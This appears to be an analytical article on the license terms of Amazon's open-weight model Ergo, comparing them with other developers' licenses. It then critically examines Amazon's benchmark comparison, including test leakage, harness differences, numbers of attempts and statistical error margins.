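Amazon lets most people and companies use Ergo free of charge, including in products they sell. The main exception is that companies above a certain size need a separate agreement with Amazon to sell access to the model. The terms are in *LICENSE.md*, a file on the model's Hugging Face page, along with an Acceptable Use Policy that limits what anyone may do with Ergo. Amazon has also published a FAQ about the license, which it last updated on December 2, 2026.

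The license covers the downloaded weights. Customers who use Ergo through Bedrock come under AWS's ordinary customer terms instead.

### Using, changing and selling copies

According to Cornelißen, people may use Ergo for research, inside a company or in a commercial product. They may also modify it, fine-tune it, and give away or sell copies. They don't have to do any of this on AWS. KBY Technologies' *Amazon Ergo Open-Weight Model*, which draws on the FAQ, notes that Amazon names two programs, SGLang and vLLM, for running Ergo on a company's own servers or with another cloud provider.

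Under the license, selling copies of Ergo is different from selling access to it. For example, a consulting firm with $100 million in annual revenue could fine-tune Ergo on insurance claims and sell the modified files to insurers, who would run them on their own machines, without asking Amazon. The firm would need Amazon's agreement to run the model itself and charge the insurers for each request.

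Anyone who passes on a copy has to include the license. The insurers would therefore receive the same conditions as the consulting firm, including the limit on selling access. Without this requirement, a large hosting company could try to escape that limit by getting its copy from someone else.

The license also forbids using Ergo to reconstruct its training data. Language models can memorize passages that appear often in their training text, and typing the start of such a passage sometimes makes the model continue it word for word. The ban may help protect personal or confidential information, but it also restricts one way of finding out what Amazon trained on, which the company didn't describe at launch. A newspaper that suspects Amazon of using its articles could breach the license by trying to extract them. It could instead measure how well Ergo predicts each word of an article, which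 hints at whether the article was in the training data. The ban probably doesn't cover this test, because it recovers no text.

### What the license leaves out

Cornelißen found no duty to credit Amazon, no rule on training other models with Ergo's outputs, and no choice of law or courts.

The license doesn't require credit, so a software company can sell an Ergo-based product under its own name without mentioning the model. Customers who care which model handles their data have to ask the company.

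The license has no terms on outputs, which is useful to developers who want to use Ergo for distillation. A startup could have Ergo solve 100,000 programming tasks and then train its own model on the solutions. Owners of closed models commonly forbid customers to build competing models this way. Ergo's limit on selling access also applies to customized versions, and it is not entirely clear whether Amazon would regard the startup's model as one. It most likely wouldn't count, because it would contain none of Ergo's parameters, but a large hosting company might want Amazon to confirm this in writing.

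If a license doesn't name its governing law, a court has to work out which law applies. EU rules usually point to the country of whoever supplies the main thing under the contract, which in a license is normally the licensor. Cornelißen reports that licensees in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom contract with Amazon Media EU S.à r.l., a Luxembourg company. For EU companies, that would probably mean Luxembourg law.

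Neither Cornelißen nor KBY Technologies describes how the license ends or how far it limits Amazon's liability. Licenses for AI models commonly end when the user breaks their terms, and commonly supply the model "as is", with no promise that it works. A company that builds a product on Ergo should read both clauses closely. If it lost the license, it would no longer have permission to run the model, even though the files would still work.

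Under the FAQ, whoever deploys the weights is responsible for testing the model and adding suitable safeguards. Bedrock customers have one extra protection. According to KBY Technologies, AWS says its indemnity, which covers certain legal claims against customers, includes Ergo's outputs.

### Who needs an agreement with Amazon

Section 3 of the license contains the rule on hosted access, and AI Founders' *Amazon's Ergo Is Free to Download* (2026) quotes its main terms. A company "must enter into a separate written agreement with Amazon" before offering Ergo, or a customized version of it, if both of these are true:

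1. The company runs a "Model as a Service business". This means that it gives third parties access to models, to run or fine-tune them, and that those third parties control the inputs and receive the outputs.
2. The company and its affiliates together have had gross revenue of more than $20 million in any 12 consecutive months.

Affiliates are normally companies that control one another or have the same controlling owner. The $20 million limit applies to all of the group's revenue, whether or not it is related to Ergo. The test uses revenue, not profit, so a hosting company that takes in $21 million and spends $25 million is over the limit.

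The table applies the rule to four imaginary companies.

| Company | Sells hosted access to Ergo? | Group revenue in 12 months | Needs an agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank that uses Ergo internally | no | $5 billion | no |
| Software firm with an Ergo support chat | no | $300 million | no |
| Small hosting startup | yes | $4 million | no |
| Conglomerate with a tiny endpoint business | yes | $8 billion, including $1 million from the endpoint | yes |

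The bank is the easiest case, because internal use never needs an agreement, however large the company is. If one of the bank's subsidiaries ran Ergo for the others, the others probably wouldn't count as third parties, but the bank would have to check the license's definition.

The software firm's support chat comes close to the definition of hosted access, because customers type the inputs and receive the outputs. But the firm can point to an exemption for using Ergo "as a component to power features of the Licensee's own product or service". Cornelißen gives a support chat as an example of a use that needs no agreement.

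It isn't obvious how much a product has to add to qualify. A programming tool that finds the relevant files, sends them to Ergo, applies its changes and runs the tests clearly offers more than access to a model. A website that just passes messages from a text box to Ergo is much closer to hosted access, even if its owner calls it a product. A large company planning something in between would be wise to ask Amazon first.

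The hosting startup can sell access to Ergo without an agreement for now, but it has to watch its revenue over every 12-month period, not just each calendar year. Suppose it earns $5 million in the first half of 2027 and $13 million in the second, then $11 million and $6 million in the two halves of 2028. It stays below $20 million in both calendar years, but it earns $24 million from July 2027 to June 2028, so it needs an agreement. Taken literally, "any" 12 months would also mean the startup still needs one after its revenue has fallen again.

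A takeover could have the same effect immediately. If a company with $1 billion in revenue bought the startup, the buyer would become an affiliate and its revenue would count.

The conglomerate needs an agreement even though its endpoint brings in only one dollar of every 8,000 it earns. It could use Ergo in its own factories and offices without an agreement.

### Why the limit falls on hosting companies

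Amazon itself sells access to Ergo, so the companies that need its agreement are also its competitors. When a developer releases weights without such a limit, any host can offer the model and compete on price, speed and location. AI Founders argues that Amazon controls this competition for Ergo, because $20 million is little for a hosting business and any provider large enough to compete with Bedrock for big corporate contracts would probably exceed it.

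The rule hasn't kept other hosts away so far. Within two days of the release, six outside providers were offering Ergo on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. AI Founders describes most of them as smaller hosts and quotes Julien Simon, who writes The AI Realist, calling the clause "a revenue gate, not a ban". It's not public whether any large host has signed an agreement.

Both points are fair, but the early listings are weak evidence of how competition will develop. Small hosts can undercut Amazon today, but successful ones will eventually reach the limit and need Amazon's permission to continue. Amazon would then be negotiating with a competitor whose customers already depend on the model. A host that expects to grow should therefore try to agree on terms well before that point.

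Customers can also rent servers from a large cloud company and run Ergo on them themselves. The cloud company then supplies computers rather than access to a model, so the rule probably doesn't apply to it. This takes more work and only makes sense for customers who can keep several expensive chips busy.

### The Acceptable Use Policy

The Acceptable Use Policy applies to everyone, including the bank and the software firm. Many of its rules are standard, such as the bans on fraud and on attacking other people's computer systems. The parts on high-risk systems, important decisions and children need more attention from ordinary businesses.

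Article 6 of the EU's AI Act defines which AI systems are high-risk. Some are products, or safety parts of products, that already need an independent check under EU law, such as many medical devices. Others are systems for sensitive purposes listed in an annex to the Act, including hiring, grading students, assessing people's creditworthiness and some police work. The Act makes exceptions for systems that do only minor or preparatory tasks.

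Amazon says it did not intend, design or test Ergo for high-risk uses. This sounds more like a warning than a ban, and Cornelißen concludes that anyone who builds such a system bears the risk alone. Amazon may also have had a legal reason for the wording. Under the Act, a company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one takes over the main legal duties. The original provider normally has to help with information and documents, unless it has clearly stated that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one. That provision covers complete systems, and Ergo is only a model, so it is uncertain how much the statement protects Amazon.

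The policy requires human oversight, testing and a notice to end users when Ergo is used for decisions that seriously affect people, in areas such as credit, medicine, employment and law. A bank could have Ergo summarize loan applications if it checks the summaries for errors, tells applicants that it uses AI and leaves the decision to a loan officer. The officer also needs enough time to question the summaries. Approving 200 applications an hour leaves 18 seconds for each, which allows little oversight.

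The two provisions overlap in this example. In the United States, the bank could comply with the policy by following its conditions for important decisions. In the EU, the same system might also be high-risk, depending on how much it influences the decision. The bank would then have the Act's duties as well.

Amazon also says that Ergo is not meant for people under 18, so a company building a homework tutor should choose another model. The answer is less clear for a game company that wants to use Ergo for support chat but has many teenage players. The cautious choice is to restrict the chat to adults or use a different model.

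### Changes to safety behavior

Amazon permits some fine-tuning of Ergo's safety behavior. The FAQ gives the example of content moderation, for which a company may make Ergo more willing to handle threats and racist abuse. A model trained to avoid such material has difficulty labeling it correctly.

The license forbids users from changing the model's safety behavior to deliberately bypass its safeguards. KBY Technologies describes these as safeguards "that Amazon disabled", but disabled safeguards would not need bypassing, so Amazon presumably means the ones it built in.

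Whether the license allows a use depends on the user's purpose, which can be impossible to determine from the model itself. One company might train Ergo to produce realistic threats so it can test its moderation system, while another might do nearly the same training to harass people. The resulting files could be almost identical, and if the first company published its version, the second could download it.

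KBY Technologies objects that Amazon cannot check what people do with Ergo on their own servers, and calls the rule "a statement of intent more than a control". The objection holds for people determined to misuse the model. They can already get modified versions from Hugging Face, although Cornelißen notes that using them breaks the license.

A rule can have some effect even if nobody can check every user. Companies with lawyers usually try to follow their licenses, especially if they have promised their customers that they do. Employees sometimes report violations, and Amazon can ask websites to take down public copies that break the terms. The rule is therefore more useful against careless companies and public distribution than against someone who uses the model in secret.

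The rule on hosted access will be much easier for Amazon to enforce, because a company that sells access to Ergo has to advertise it publicly to find customers, where Amazon can see it.

### Why Ergo is not open source

Ergo is "a fully open-weights model", as Amazon says in its announcement, but it isn't open source. The usual standard for open-source licenses is the Open Source Definition, a list of ten conditions maintained by the nonprofit Open Source Initiative, and Ergo's license fails to meet at least two of them.

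One condition is that a license must not stop people from using a program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research, but the Acceptable Use Policy restricts several fields. Another is that everyone who receives a copy must get the same rights without having to agree to an additional license. The rule on hosted access conflicts with this because large hosts need an additional agreement. The same rule arguably breaks a third condition, which forbids discrimination against groups of people.

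Removing the $20 million rule would not make Ergo open source, because the use policy would remain, and even a ban on fraud conflicts with the open source definition. This strictness is practical, because fraud is already illegal, and a company combining 50 programs would have to study 50 lists of forbidden uses if every developer added its own. Supporters of use policies answer that a powerful AI model can do more harm than most software and that some of its misuses aren't illegal yet. That is a reasonable argument for restricting a model, but the restricted model still wouldn't meet the definition.

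The Open Source Initiative published a separate definition of open source AI in 2024. It requires enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially similar system. Amazon disclosed far less than that about Ergo at launch.

For a company that wants a coding model for its own programmers, the main difference from open source is some extra legal work. Many companies approve common licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0 in advance, but their lawyers will have to read Amazon's. Thomas Claburn of The Register, whom AI Founders quotes, wrote that the weights may be open but "what you can do with them is not," which is too harsh a description of what most users face.

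### How other developers' licenses compare

Developers of other open-weight models also treat large companies differently, but they set the limits in different places.

Nvidia distributes Nemotron 3 Ultra under OpenMDW 1.1, a standard license for AI models. AI Founders, citing Simon, reports that this license has no revenue limit. In its separate general license for open models, Nvidia permits commercial use and modified versions and claims no ownership of what the models write (NVIDIA, 2026).

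The license for GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, also sets a condition for hosting companies. But according to a comparison in Towards AI that AI Founders cites, that condition applies only to companies with more than $10 billion in revenue, 500 times the limit in Ergo's license, so it affects almost no independent hosts.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an older relative of Kimi K3.1 Pro, under a modified MIT license in 2025. Companies of any size could host it. If a product using it had more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, the company had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. Moonshot may have chosen different terms for K3.1 Pro, so a company deciding between that model and Ergo can't rely on K2's license.

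Some developers restrict ordinary business users more than Amazon does. Liquid AI's *LFM License* is based on Apache 2.0 but withdraws commercial rights from companies with more than $10 million in annual revenue. IntuitionLabs' *open weight ai model licenses* describes an even stricter license, Mistral AI's MNPL, which requires anyone supplying a covered model commercially to get a separate license, whatever their revenue. Mistral uses different licenses for different models, so the MNPL may not apply to the Mistral Large 4 in Amazon's comparison.

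| Model or license | Main commercial condition | Applies above |
|---|---|---|
| Ergo | agreement needed to sell hosted access | $20 million in any 12 months |
| GLM 5.3 | condition on hosting | $10 billion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | no condition based on revenue | not applicable |
| Kimi K2 | product must display the model's name | $20 million a month or 100 million monthly users |
| Liquid AI's LFM models | no free commercial use | $10 million a year |
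| Mistral models under the MNPL | separate license needed for commercial supply | any revenue |

The differences partly reflect how each developer hopes to earn money. Liquid AI wants larger businesses to pay for using its models, so its limit covers all commercial use. Amazon can let a bank with $5 billion in revenue use Ergo for free because the bank may still rent Amazon's servers. Amazon would lose more if another company sold Ergo in competition with Bedrock. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, so it benefits when more companies run its models on them.

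The bank could thus use Ergo or Nemotron 3 Ultra without paying for a license, but not one of Liquid AI's models. A hosting company with $50 million in revenue would have the most freedom with Nemotron, but that model did very poorly on Amazon's coding tests. GLM 5.3 is a more realistic alternative, since it came within five points of Ergo on DeepSWE and the host's revenue is far below the limit in GLM's license. But GLM 5.3 is a Chinese model, and some of the host's customers may want an American one for that reason.

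## How does Ergo score in Amazon's own comparison?

In Amazon's figures, Ergo is well ahead of other American open-weight models at coding, close to the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro on most tests, and behind the best closed models, often by a wide margin. The table gives Amazon's scores on all twelve benchmarks for Ergo and the best rival of each kind. The last row is an Elo rating, the type used in chess, and the other scores are out of 100.

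| Benchmark | Ergo | Best other open-weight model | Best other US open-weight model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMR-Bench: AI SWE | 65.4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 58.6 | Inkling 2 Small, 51.3 | Opus 5.5, 85.3 |
| FMR-Bench: Ultra Long Horizon | 20.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 13.1 | Inkling 2 Small, 6.0 | Fable 5.2, 72.6 |
| FMR-Bench: Code Quality | 32.1 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 28.1 | Inkling 2 Small, 26.6 | Fable 5.2, 51.6 |
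| DeepSWE | 74.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 77.9 | Inkling 2 Small, 67.3 | Fable 5.2, 75.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | GLM 5.3, 30.2 | Inkling 2 Small, 25.9 | Fable 5.2, 69.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 63.3 | Inkling 2 Small, 12.9 | Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 65.2 |
| ProgramBench | 23.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 24.1 | Inkling 2 Small, 12.2 | Opus 5.5, 68.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 35.7 | Inkling 2 Small, 2.9 | Fable 5.2, 70.2 |
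| FrontierML | 24.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 29.6 | Inkling 2 Small, 8.8 | Opus 5.5, 57.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 73.3 | Muse Spark Open, 49.7 | Fable 5.2, 76.4 |
| GDPval-AA 1.0 | 86.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 89.0 | Inkling 2 Small, 88.4 | Opus 5.5, 90.8 |
| Briefcase-AA 1.1 | 1615 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 1672 | Inkling 2 Small, 1527 | Opus 5.5, 1797 |

EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) says Inkling 2 Small was made by the American startup Thinking Machines Lab. Beam's maker is unclear, but this doesn't affect the table, because at least one American rival beats Beam on every benchmark.

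### What the benchmarks measure

In *Evaluating agents on the Hub*, Rogge (2026) describes a typical agentic task as a container, an isolated computing environment that holds a whole project. A program called a harness runs the model's commands there and returns the results, sometimes over hundreds of steps. Grading may need a second container or another language model as a judge.

Three rows come from FMR-Bench, Amazon's internal benchmark. AI SWE and Ultra Long Horizon both use pass@1. Judging by their names, the first consists of software engineering tasks and the second of much longer jobs. Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes per AI SWE task. Code Quality uses a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader checks one by one. A rubric can cover things that automatic tests miss, such as whether another programmer could understand the code, but the result depends on the grader, and Amazon doesn't say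 who or what did the grading.

DeepSWE, from the data company Datacurve, has 113 tasks based on real software engineering, according to the unofficial *DeepSWE Benchmark Report*. The DeepLearning.AI article *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* explains why testers wanted such benchmarks. For years they relied on SWE-bench, which mainly measures how well a model fixes bugs and solves other basic problems. Models eventually scored close to 100 percent on it, possibly because its problems had ended up in their training data. DeepSWE and ProgramBench are more complex, and their problems were less likely to be in that data.

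In ProgramBench, an agent receives a finished program and its documentation, but not the source code, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The benchmark's 200 programs range from small command-line tools to large, widely used software. Amazon reports the share that a model "almost resolved", meaning the new program passed at least 95 percent of the tests.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 both have an agent complete tasks by typing commands in a terminal. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, describes both on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in areas such as system administration, data processing and security. Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 has 70 tasks from scientific research, including 19 in the life sciences and 17 each in the physical and mathematical sciences. An agent gets credit for a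 task only if its work passes every test.

Amazon says less about FrontierSWE v2 and FrontierML. *Amazon Ergo vs. Claude Opus 5.5* (Aleinikov, 2026) counts FrontierSWE v2 among the long engineering tests, and Amazon lists FrontierML under science and machine learning. For both, the table gives only a "Score", which could be the share of tasks solved or an average that includes partial credit.

The other three benchmarks cover office work. AutomationBench-AA is a version of a benchmark from Zapier, a company that connects business software. The agent has to complete a job across simulated applications such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Artificial Analysis divides the checks for each task into objectives, which the agent has to achieve, and guardrails, which it must not violate. Suppose an agent has to remind five customers about unpaid bills without writing to anyone who has already paid.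 If it reminds four of them, it might score 80 percent, but it scores zero if it also writes to a customer who has paid.

GDPval-AA uses tasks that OpenAI collected from 44 occupations. The model has to produce a file that someone in the job might deliver, such as a spreadsheet or a presentation.

Briefcase-AA, which Artificial Analysis calls AA-Briefcase, simulates business projects that last several weeks. The agent searches emails, chat records, interview transcripts and spreadsheets, then writes the requested documents. Language models grade each submission against a rubric and compare pairs of submissions on analysis and presentation. Artificial Analysis combines these judgments into one Elo rating. The harness provides an image-viewing tool only to models that can use one, so Ergo worked without it.

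The next table shows the size of each benchmark and who ran the models. Amazon marks the scores it took from public leaderboards. The task counts are for the full benchmarks, but Amazon may have used fewer tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|
| FMR-Bench, all three rows | not given | Amazon |
| DeepSWE | 113 | Amazon |
| FrontierSWE v2 | not given | Amazon, except five models |
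| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | Amazon, except two models |
| ProgramBench | 200 | Amazon, except one model |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 70 | Amazon, except one model |
| FrontierML | not given | Amazon, except two models |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 | Artificial Analysis |
| GDPval-AA 1.0 | 220 in OpenAI's public set | Amazon |
| Briefcase-AA 1.1 | 91 | Artificial Analysis |

Amazon's own runs produced 119 of the 156 scores in its comparison, including all of Ergo's except those on AutomationBench-AA and Briefcase-AA.

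### Amazon's claims about Ergo's rank

Amazon claims that Ergo ranks first among American open-weight models on seven coding benchmarks: the three parts of FMR-Bench, DeepSWE, FrontierSWE v2, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and ProgramBench. The claim is correct, and Ergo leads Inkling 2 Small by 5.5 points on Code Quality, the narrowest gap, and by 33.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the widest. It also leads the other American models on four of the five remaining benchmarks, but Inkling 2 Small and Muse Spark Open both score higher on GDPval-AA.

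Amazon also says, correctly, that Ergo ranks first or second among all the open-weight models on those seven benchmarks. Over all twelve benchmarks, Ergo is first among the eight open-weight models on four, second on seven and sixth on GDPval-AA. However, three of the four first places are on Amazon's private benchmark, and the fourth is on FrontierSWE v2, where Ergo leads GLM 5.3 by just 1.3 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks.

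Ergo's sixth place on GDPval-AA is weak evidence of how good it is at office work, because the test doesn't distinguish models well. The weakest model is only 12 points behind the strongest, and Ergo would be third with 1.3 more points. Fable 5.2, the best or joint best closed model on seven of the other benchmarks, scores 84.4, less than Ergo. Nemotron 3 Ultra scores 78.7, although it scores below 5 on every other benchmark that uses the same scale.

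Amazon's comparison of Ergo with older closed models is well supported. Amazon reports that Ergo beats GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on the held-out tasks. Ergo also beats both on eight of the nine public benchmarks, though its lead over Opus 4.8 on FrontierSWE v2 is tiny (31.5 to 31.2). But on AutomationBench-AA, which Amazon didn't run, Ergo scores 70.0 and GPT-5.5 scores 47.3.

The phrase "in the mix with the frontier" is harder to defend. The chart it introduces shows Ergo solving 65.4 percent of the AI SWE tasks, compared with 80.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 85.3 percent for Opus 5.5. Ergo fails on about 35 tasks in 100 and Opus 5.5 on about 15, so a company using Ergo would have to check and repair more than twice as many failures as with Opus 5.5.

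Amazon's charts also omit Fable 5.2, which is in the full table, and this raises Ergo by one place. Ergo is second in the DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA charts but third on both benchmarks when Fable 5.2 is included. On Terminal-Bench Science, it falls from fourth to fifth. Amazon correctly notes under the charts that the ranks cover only the models shown, but the note is easy to miss.

### Why Ergo beats Opus 5.5 on one coding test and gets half its score on another

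Ergo scores 74.2 on DeepSWE, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 71.3, but only 31.5 on FrontierSWE v2, where Opus 5.5 scores 62.3. Both benchmarks are about software engineering, so the size of the reversal is surprising.

DeepSWE no longer separates strong models well. The table below shows how much OpenAI's and Anthropic's models improved between generations.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra | Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5 |
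|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 69.2 to 71.2 | 60.1 to 71.3 |
| AI SWE | 55.3 to 80.8 | 40.8 to 85.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 13.1 to 58.3 | 20.8 to 65.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 9.3 to 65.5 | 31.2 to 62.3 |

GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-5.5 by only 2 points on DeepSWE, compared with 25.5 points on AI SWE and even more on the other two. This is most likely because DeepSWE has a practical ceiling not far above 75. Some of its tasks may be ambiguous, or their tests may reject valid solutions. Models that have reached the ceiling would differ by only a few points, even if they differ much more on harder work. Leaked solutions are another possible explanation. DeepSWE's tasks were new when it came out, but developers have since had time to train on them or on similar ones, deliberately or not.

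The rest of the explanation is probably task length. Opus 5.5 scores 1.3 times as high as Ergo on AI SWE and 2.9 times as high on Ultra Long Horizon. Amazon ran both models on both benchmarks, so this difference doesn't come from combining its results with someone else's. AutomationBench-AA also fits the pattern. Artificial Analysis stops agents after 50 turns on it, and Ergo scores 70.0 to Opus 5.5's 69.5. On Briefcase-AA, which allows up to 500 turns, Opus 5.5 leads by 182 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, that means a judge would prefer its work about 74 percent of the time.

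Aleinikov also concludes from Amazon's figures that Ergo is weaker on long engineering tasks, and says that Opus 5.5 leads by a factor of two to three. This is true for FrontierSWE v2 and Ultra Long Horizon, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Aleinikov's third example, Opus 5.5 leads by a factor of only 1.4.

Long jobs must need abilities that DeepSWE hardly measures. These might include noticing that a decision made an hour ago was wrong, or remembering the original goal after hundreds of commands. Small errors adding up over a long job wouldn't be enough to explain the result. Suppose a job consisted of five DeepSWE tasks in a row, and a model had to solve all of them. At 74.2 percent per task, Ergo would finish 22 percent of such jobs (0.742⁵). At 71.3 percent, Opus 5.5 would finish 18 percent, so Ergo would still be ahead.

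Factors other than length also affect the scores. Ergo's score on Terminal-Bench Science is about a third of Opus 5.5's. Those tasks require scientific knowledge as well as persistence, and Ergo may have less of that knowledge because Amazon designed it for software and business work.

Amazon also promotes Ergo for long tasks, but its own results there are modest. Ergo fails four out of five tasks on Ultra Long Horizon, though that is still the best score of any open-weight model in the table. A team that wants to leave Ergo to work on a whole project overnight should expect to supervise it. Based on these figures, there is much less reason to pay for a closed model for shorter work.

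### Is FMR-Bench the most objective measure?

Amazon has a reasonable argument for calling its held-out tasks "the most objective measure" of Ergo. The history of SWE-bench suggests that leaks of public tasks are a problem, and people outside the company that trained a model can't easily tell how much of its score comes from memorization. Amazon's tasks also come from real work, while many public tasks were written or selected to make a good test.

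The results give some further reason to trust Amazon's private benchmark, AI SWE. A competitor beats Amazon by 20 points on it, which would be unlikely if Amazon had rigged the test. The models also rank in a similar order on AI SWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0, with the newest closed models near the top and Beam and Nemotron 3 Ultra at the bottom. This suggests that AI SWE measures general programming ability, not just knowledge about Amazon.

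But the order differs in the comparison that matters most to Amazon. Ergo beats Kimi K3.1 Pro on all three parts of FMR-Bench and loses to it on eight of the nine public benchmarks. One possible explanation is that Kimi benefited from seeing public tasks in training, in which case FMR-Bench is the more accurate comparison. Another is that Ergo has an advantage on Amazon's tasks, for example because Amazon trained it on similar work from the same businesses.

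AutomationBench-AA and Briefcase-AA help decide between these explanations. Artificial Analysis keeps the tasks for both private, as Amazon does for FMR-Bench, but it doesn't sell any of the models in the comparison, and it ran all thirteen itself. Kimi beats Ergo on both, by 3.3 points and 57 Elo points. Kimi can't have memorized the private tasks, so its lead on public benchmarks probably isn't all due to leaks. This evidence is partial, because these two benchmarks cover office work and Ergo's wins are in programming. Kimi's developers could also have trained on the public tasks in AutomationBench, which resemble the private ones.

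A developer can fit a model to a private benchmark without training on it, by using the benchmark to choose between the candidate versions that developers normally produce before a release. Suppose Amazon had ten equally good candidates, and luck typically moved each one's score up or down by 2 points. The highest of the ten scores would be about 3 points too high, and customers would see that inflated score if Amazon released that candidate and published the same score. It isn't known whether Amazon used FMR-Bench in this way. Amazon could rule out the problem by keeping a set of tasks that it runs only once, after it has chosen the final model.

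Outsiders also can't inspect the tasks, so they can't look for mistakes in the tests, check whether the Code Quality rubric favors Amazon's house style, or see whether the tasks resemble their own work. An insurance company, for example, might care about old accounting software but not about chip design.

Amazon sells Ergo and also wrote, ran and graded FMR-Bench, so "objective" is the wrong word for the test. It is still useful evidence that Ergo can do the kind of work Amazon does. The large gaps in scores deserve more weight than the 4 to 7.4 points between Ergo and Kimi. The benchmark would be much more convincing if Amazon let an outside tester run the models on the private tasks and publish the results.

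### Mixing Amazon's runs with leaderboard results

For five of the benchmarks, Amazon combines its own results with scores from public leaderboards. Companies often do this because running an agent on long tasks can be expensive. A score from someone with no reason to make a competitor look bad can also be fairer. But two scores in the same row may come from different tests.

The harness is one reason, because it determines which tools a model has, how many steps it can take and what happens when the text fills its context window. Artificial Analysis, for example, runs Terminal-Bench 4.0 with a simple harness called mini-swe-agent, limits the agent to 500 steps and never shortens its record of earlier work. Another tester might allow more time or summarize earlier steps so the agent can continue. Many models also have an adjustable reasoning effort, which controls how much they write before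 they act.

Reasoning effort can change scores substantially. Artificial Analysis sets its Briefcase-AA scale so that GPT-5.5 at medium effort scores 1000. Amazon's table lists GPT-5.5 at 1135, presumably at a higher effort setting. This 135-point difference is more than twice the gap between Kimi and Ergo on the same benchmark.

GLM 5.3's score on Terminal-Bench-Science also differs between sources. On the benchmark's own leaderboard, the model solves 8.1 percent of the tasks using the Claude Code harness. Amazon's table lists 5.7 percent, from an "independently run public leaderboard" that it doesn't name. If both testers made three attempts at each of the 70 tasks, as Artificial Analysis does, the scores correspond to 17 and 12 successes in 210 attempts. Either a different harness or chance could explain the gap.

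These details matter most for FrontierSWE v2, the only public benchmark on which Amazon puts Ergo first among open-weight models. Ergo's 31.5 comes from Amazon's run, while GLM 5.3's 30.2 comes from a leaderboard. Two testers can get scores more than 1.3 points apart for the same model, as happened with GLM 5.3's two science scores. It would be safer to call this a three-way tie with Kimi, which was close behind at 29.3 in Amazon's run.

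Ergo's second place to Kimi on Terminal-Bench 4.0 doesn't have this problem, because Amazon ran both models. If anything, a developer's tests tend to favor its own model, and Amazon's engineers know which settings suit Ergo and have less reason to look for the best ones for Kimi. Kimi still leads by 17 points, which makes the result more credible.

### Number of attempts and error margins

Amazon's results table gives no error margins, harnesses, reasoning settings or number of attempts. Developers often put such details in the model card. Amazon's Hugging Face page gained an "Eval Results" label between December 1 and 2, which suggests someone added test results to the page after the release. The label alone doesn't show whether those results include the settings.

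The Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores can still be used to estimate how many attempts Amazon probably made at each task. One attempt at each of the 66 tasks couldn't produce Ergo's 46.2 percent, because solving 30 would give 45.5 percent and solving 31 would give 47.0. Two attempts per task could produce 46.2 percent (61 successes out of 132), but not Kimi's 63.3. If every model had the same number of attempts at all 66 tasks, the smallest number per task that fits all eleven of Amazon's own scores is eight, which would mean Ergo succeeded in 244 of 528 attempts.

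The fit is unlikely to be a coincidence. With 528 attempts, only about half of all scores with one decimal place are possible, so the chance that ten unrelated nonzero scores would all fit is about 1 in 600. Eight attempts per task is also the smallest number that fits Amazon's thirteen DeepSWE scores. It doesn't fit the Terminal-Bench Science scores, where Muse Spark Open and Beam both have 1.0 percent, because five successes in 560 attempts would round to 0.9 percent and six to 1.1. Amazon may have used a different number of attempts there or excluded some that crashed.

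If Amazon did make eight attempts per task, that is better than the three Artificial Analysis makes, and it removes much of the luck within each task. It doesn't remove the luck in which tasks are in the benchmark. For n tasks and a true success rate of p, the typical error of a score is at most about:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Ergo scored about 74.2 percent on DeepSWE's 113 tasks, with a standard error of 4.1 percentage points. Its true success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be two standard errors higher or lower, a range of 66 to 82 percent.

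Comparisons between two models are more precise because both face the same tasks. The uncertainty depends on how many tasks only one of them solves. Ergo's 2.9-point lead over Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE amounts to about three tasks. If Ergo solved ten tasks that Opus 5.5 failed, and Opus 5.5 solved seven that Ergo failed, the typical error of the difference would be the square root of 17, or about four tasks, which is larger than the lead. Amazon's figures therefore don't establish that Ergo is better than Opus 5.5 even at DeepSWE tasks. They also don't establish that Kimi is better than Ergo at these tasks, since Kimi's lead is only about four tasks.

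Kimi's leads on the two Terminal-Bench tests are more solid, at about eleven tasks out of 66 and ten out of 70. The first lead could be luck only if the benchmark happened to include unusually many tasks that suit Kimi.

Nobody outside Amazon can do this calculation for FMR-Bench, because Amazon hasn't published the number of tasks. Ergo leads Kimi on AI SWE by 6.8 points, which could well be luck if there are 100 tasks (a lead of about seven tasks) but probably isn't if there are 1,000 (a lead of 68). Amazon has little reason to withhold the number, since publishing it would reveal nothing about the content of the tasks.

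Amazon's announcement listed Ergo's Terminal-Bench 4.0 score as 46.2. That score and the rest of the results table were the same on December 1 and December 2.

### Nemotron's near-zero scores and the missing models

Nemotron 3 Ultra scores 0.0 on four of Amazon's benchmarks and less than 5 on six more. As with its DeepSWE score, the cause may be a problem with the test setup and not just a lack of ability. For example, a model that writes its commands in a format the harness doesn't recognize will fail every task, however capable it is.

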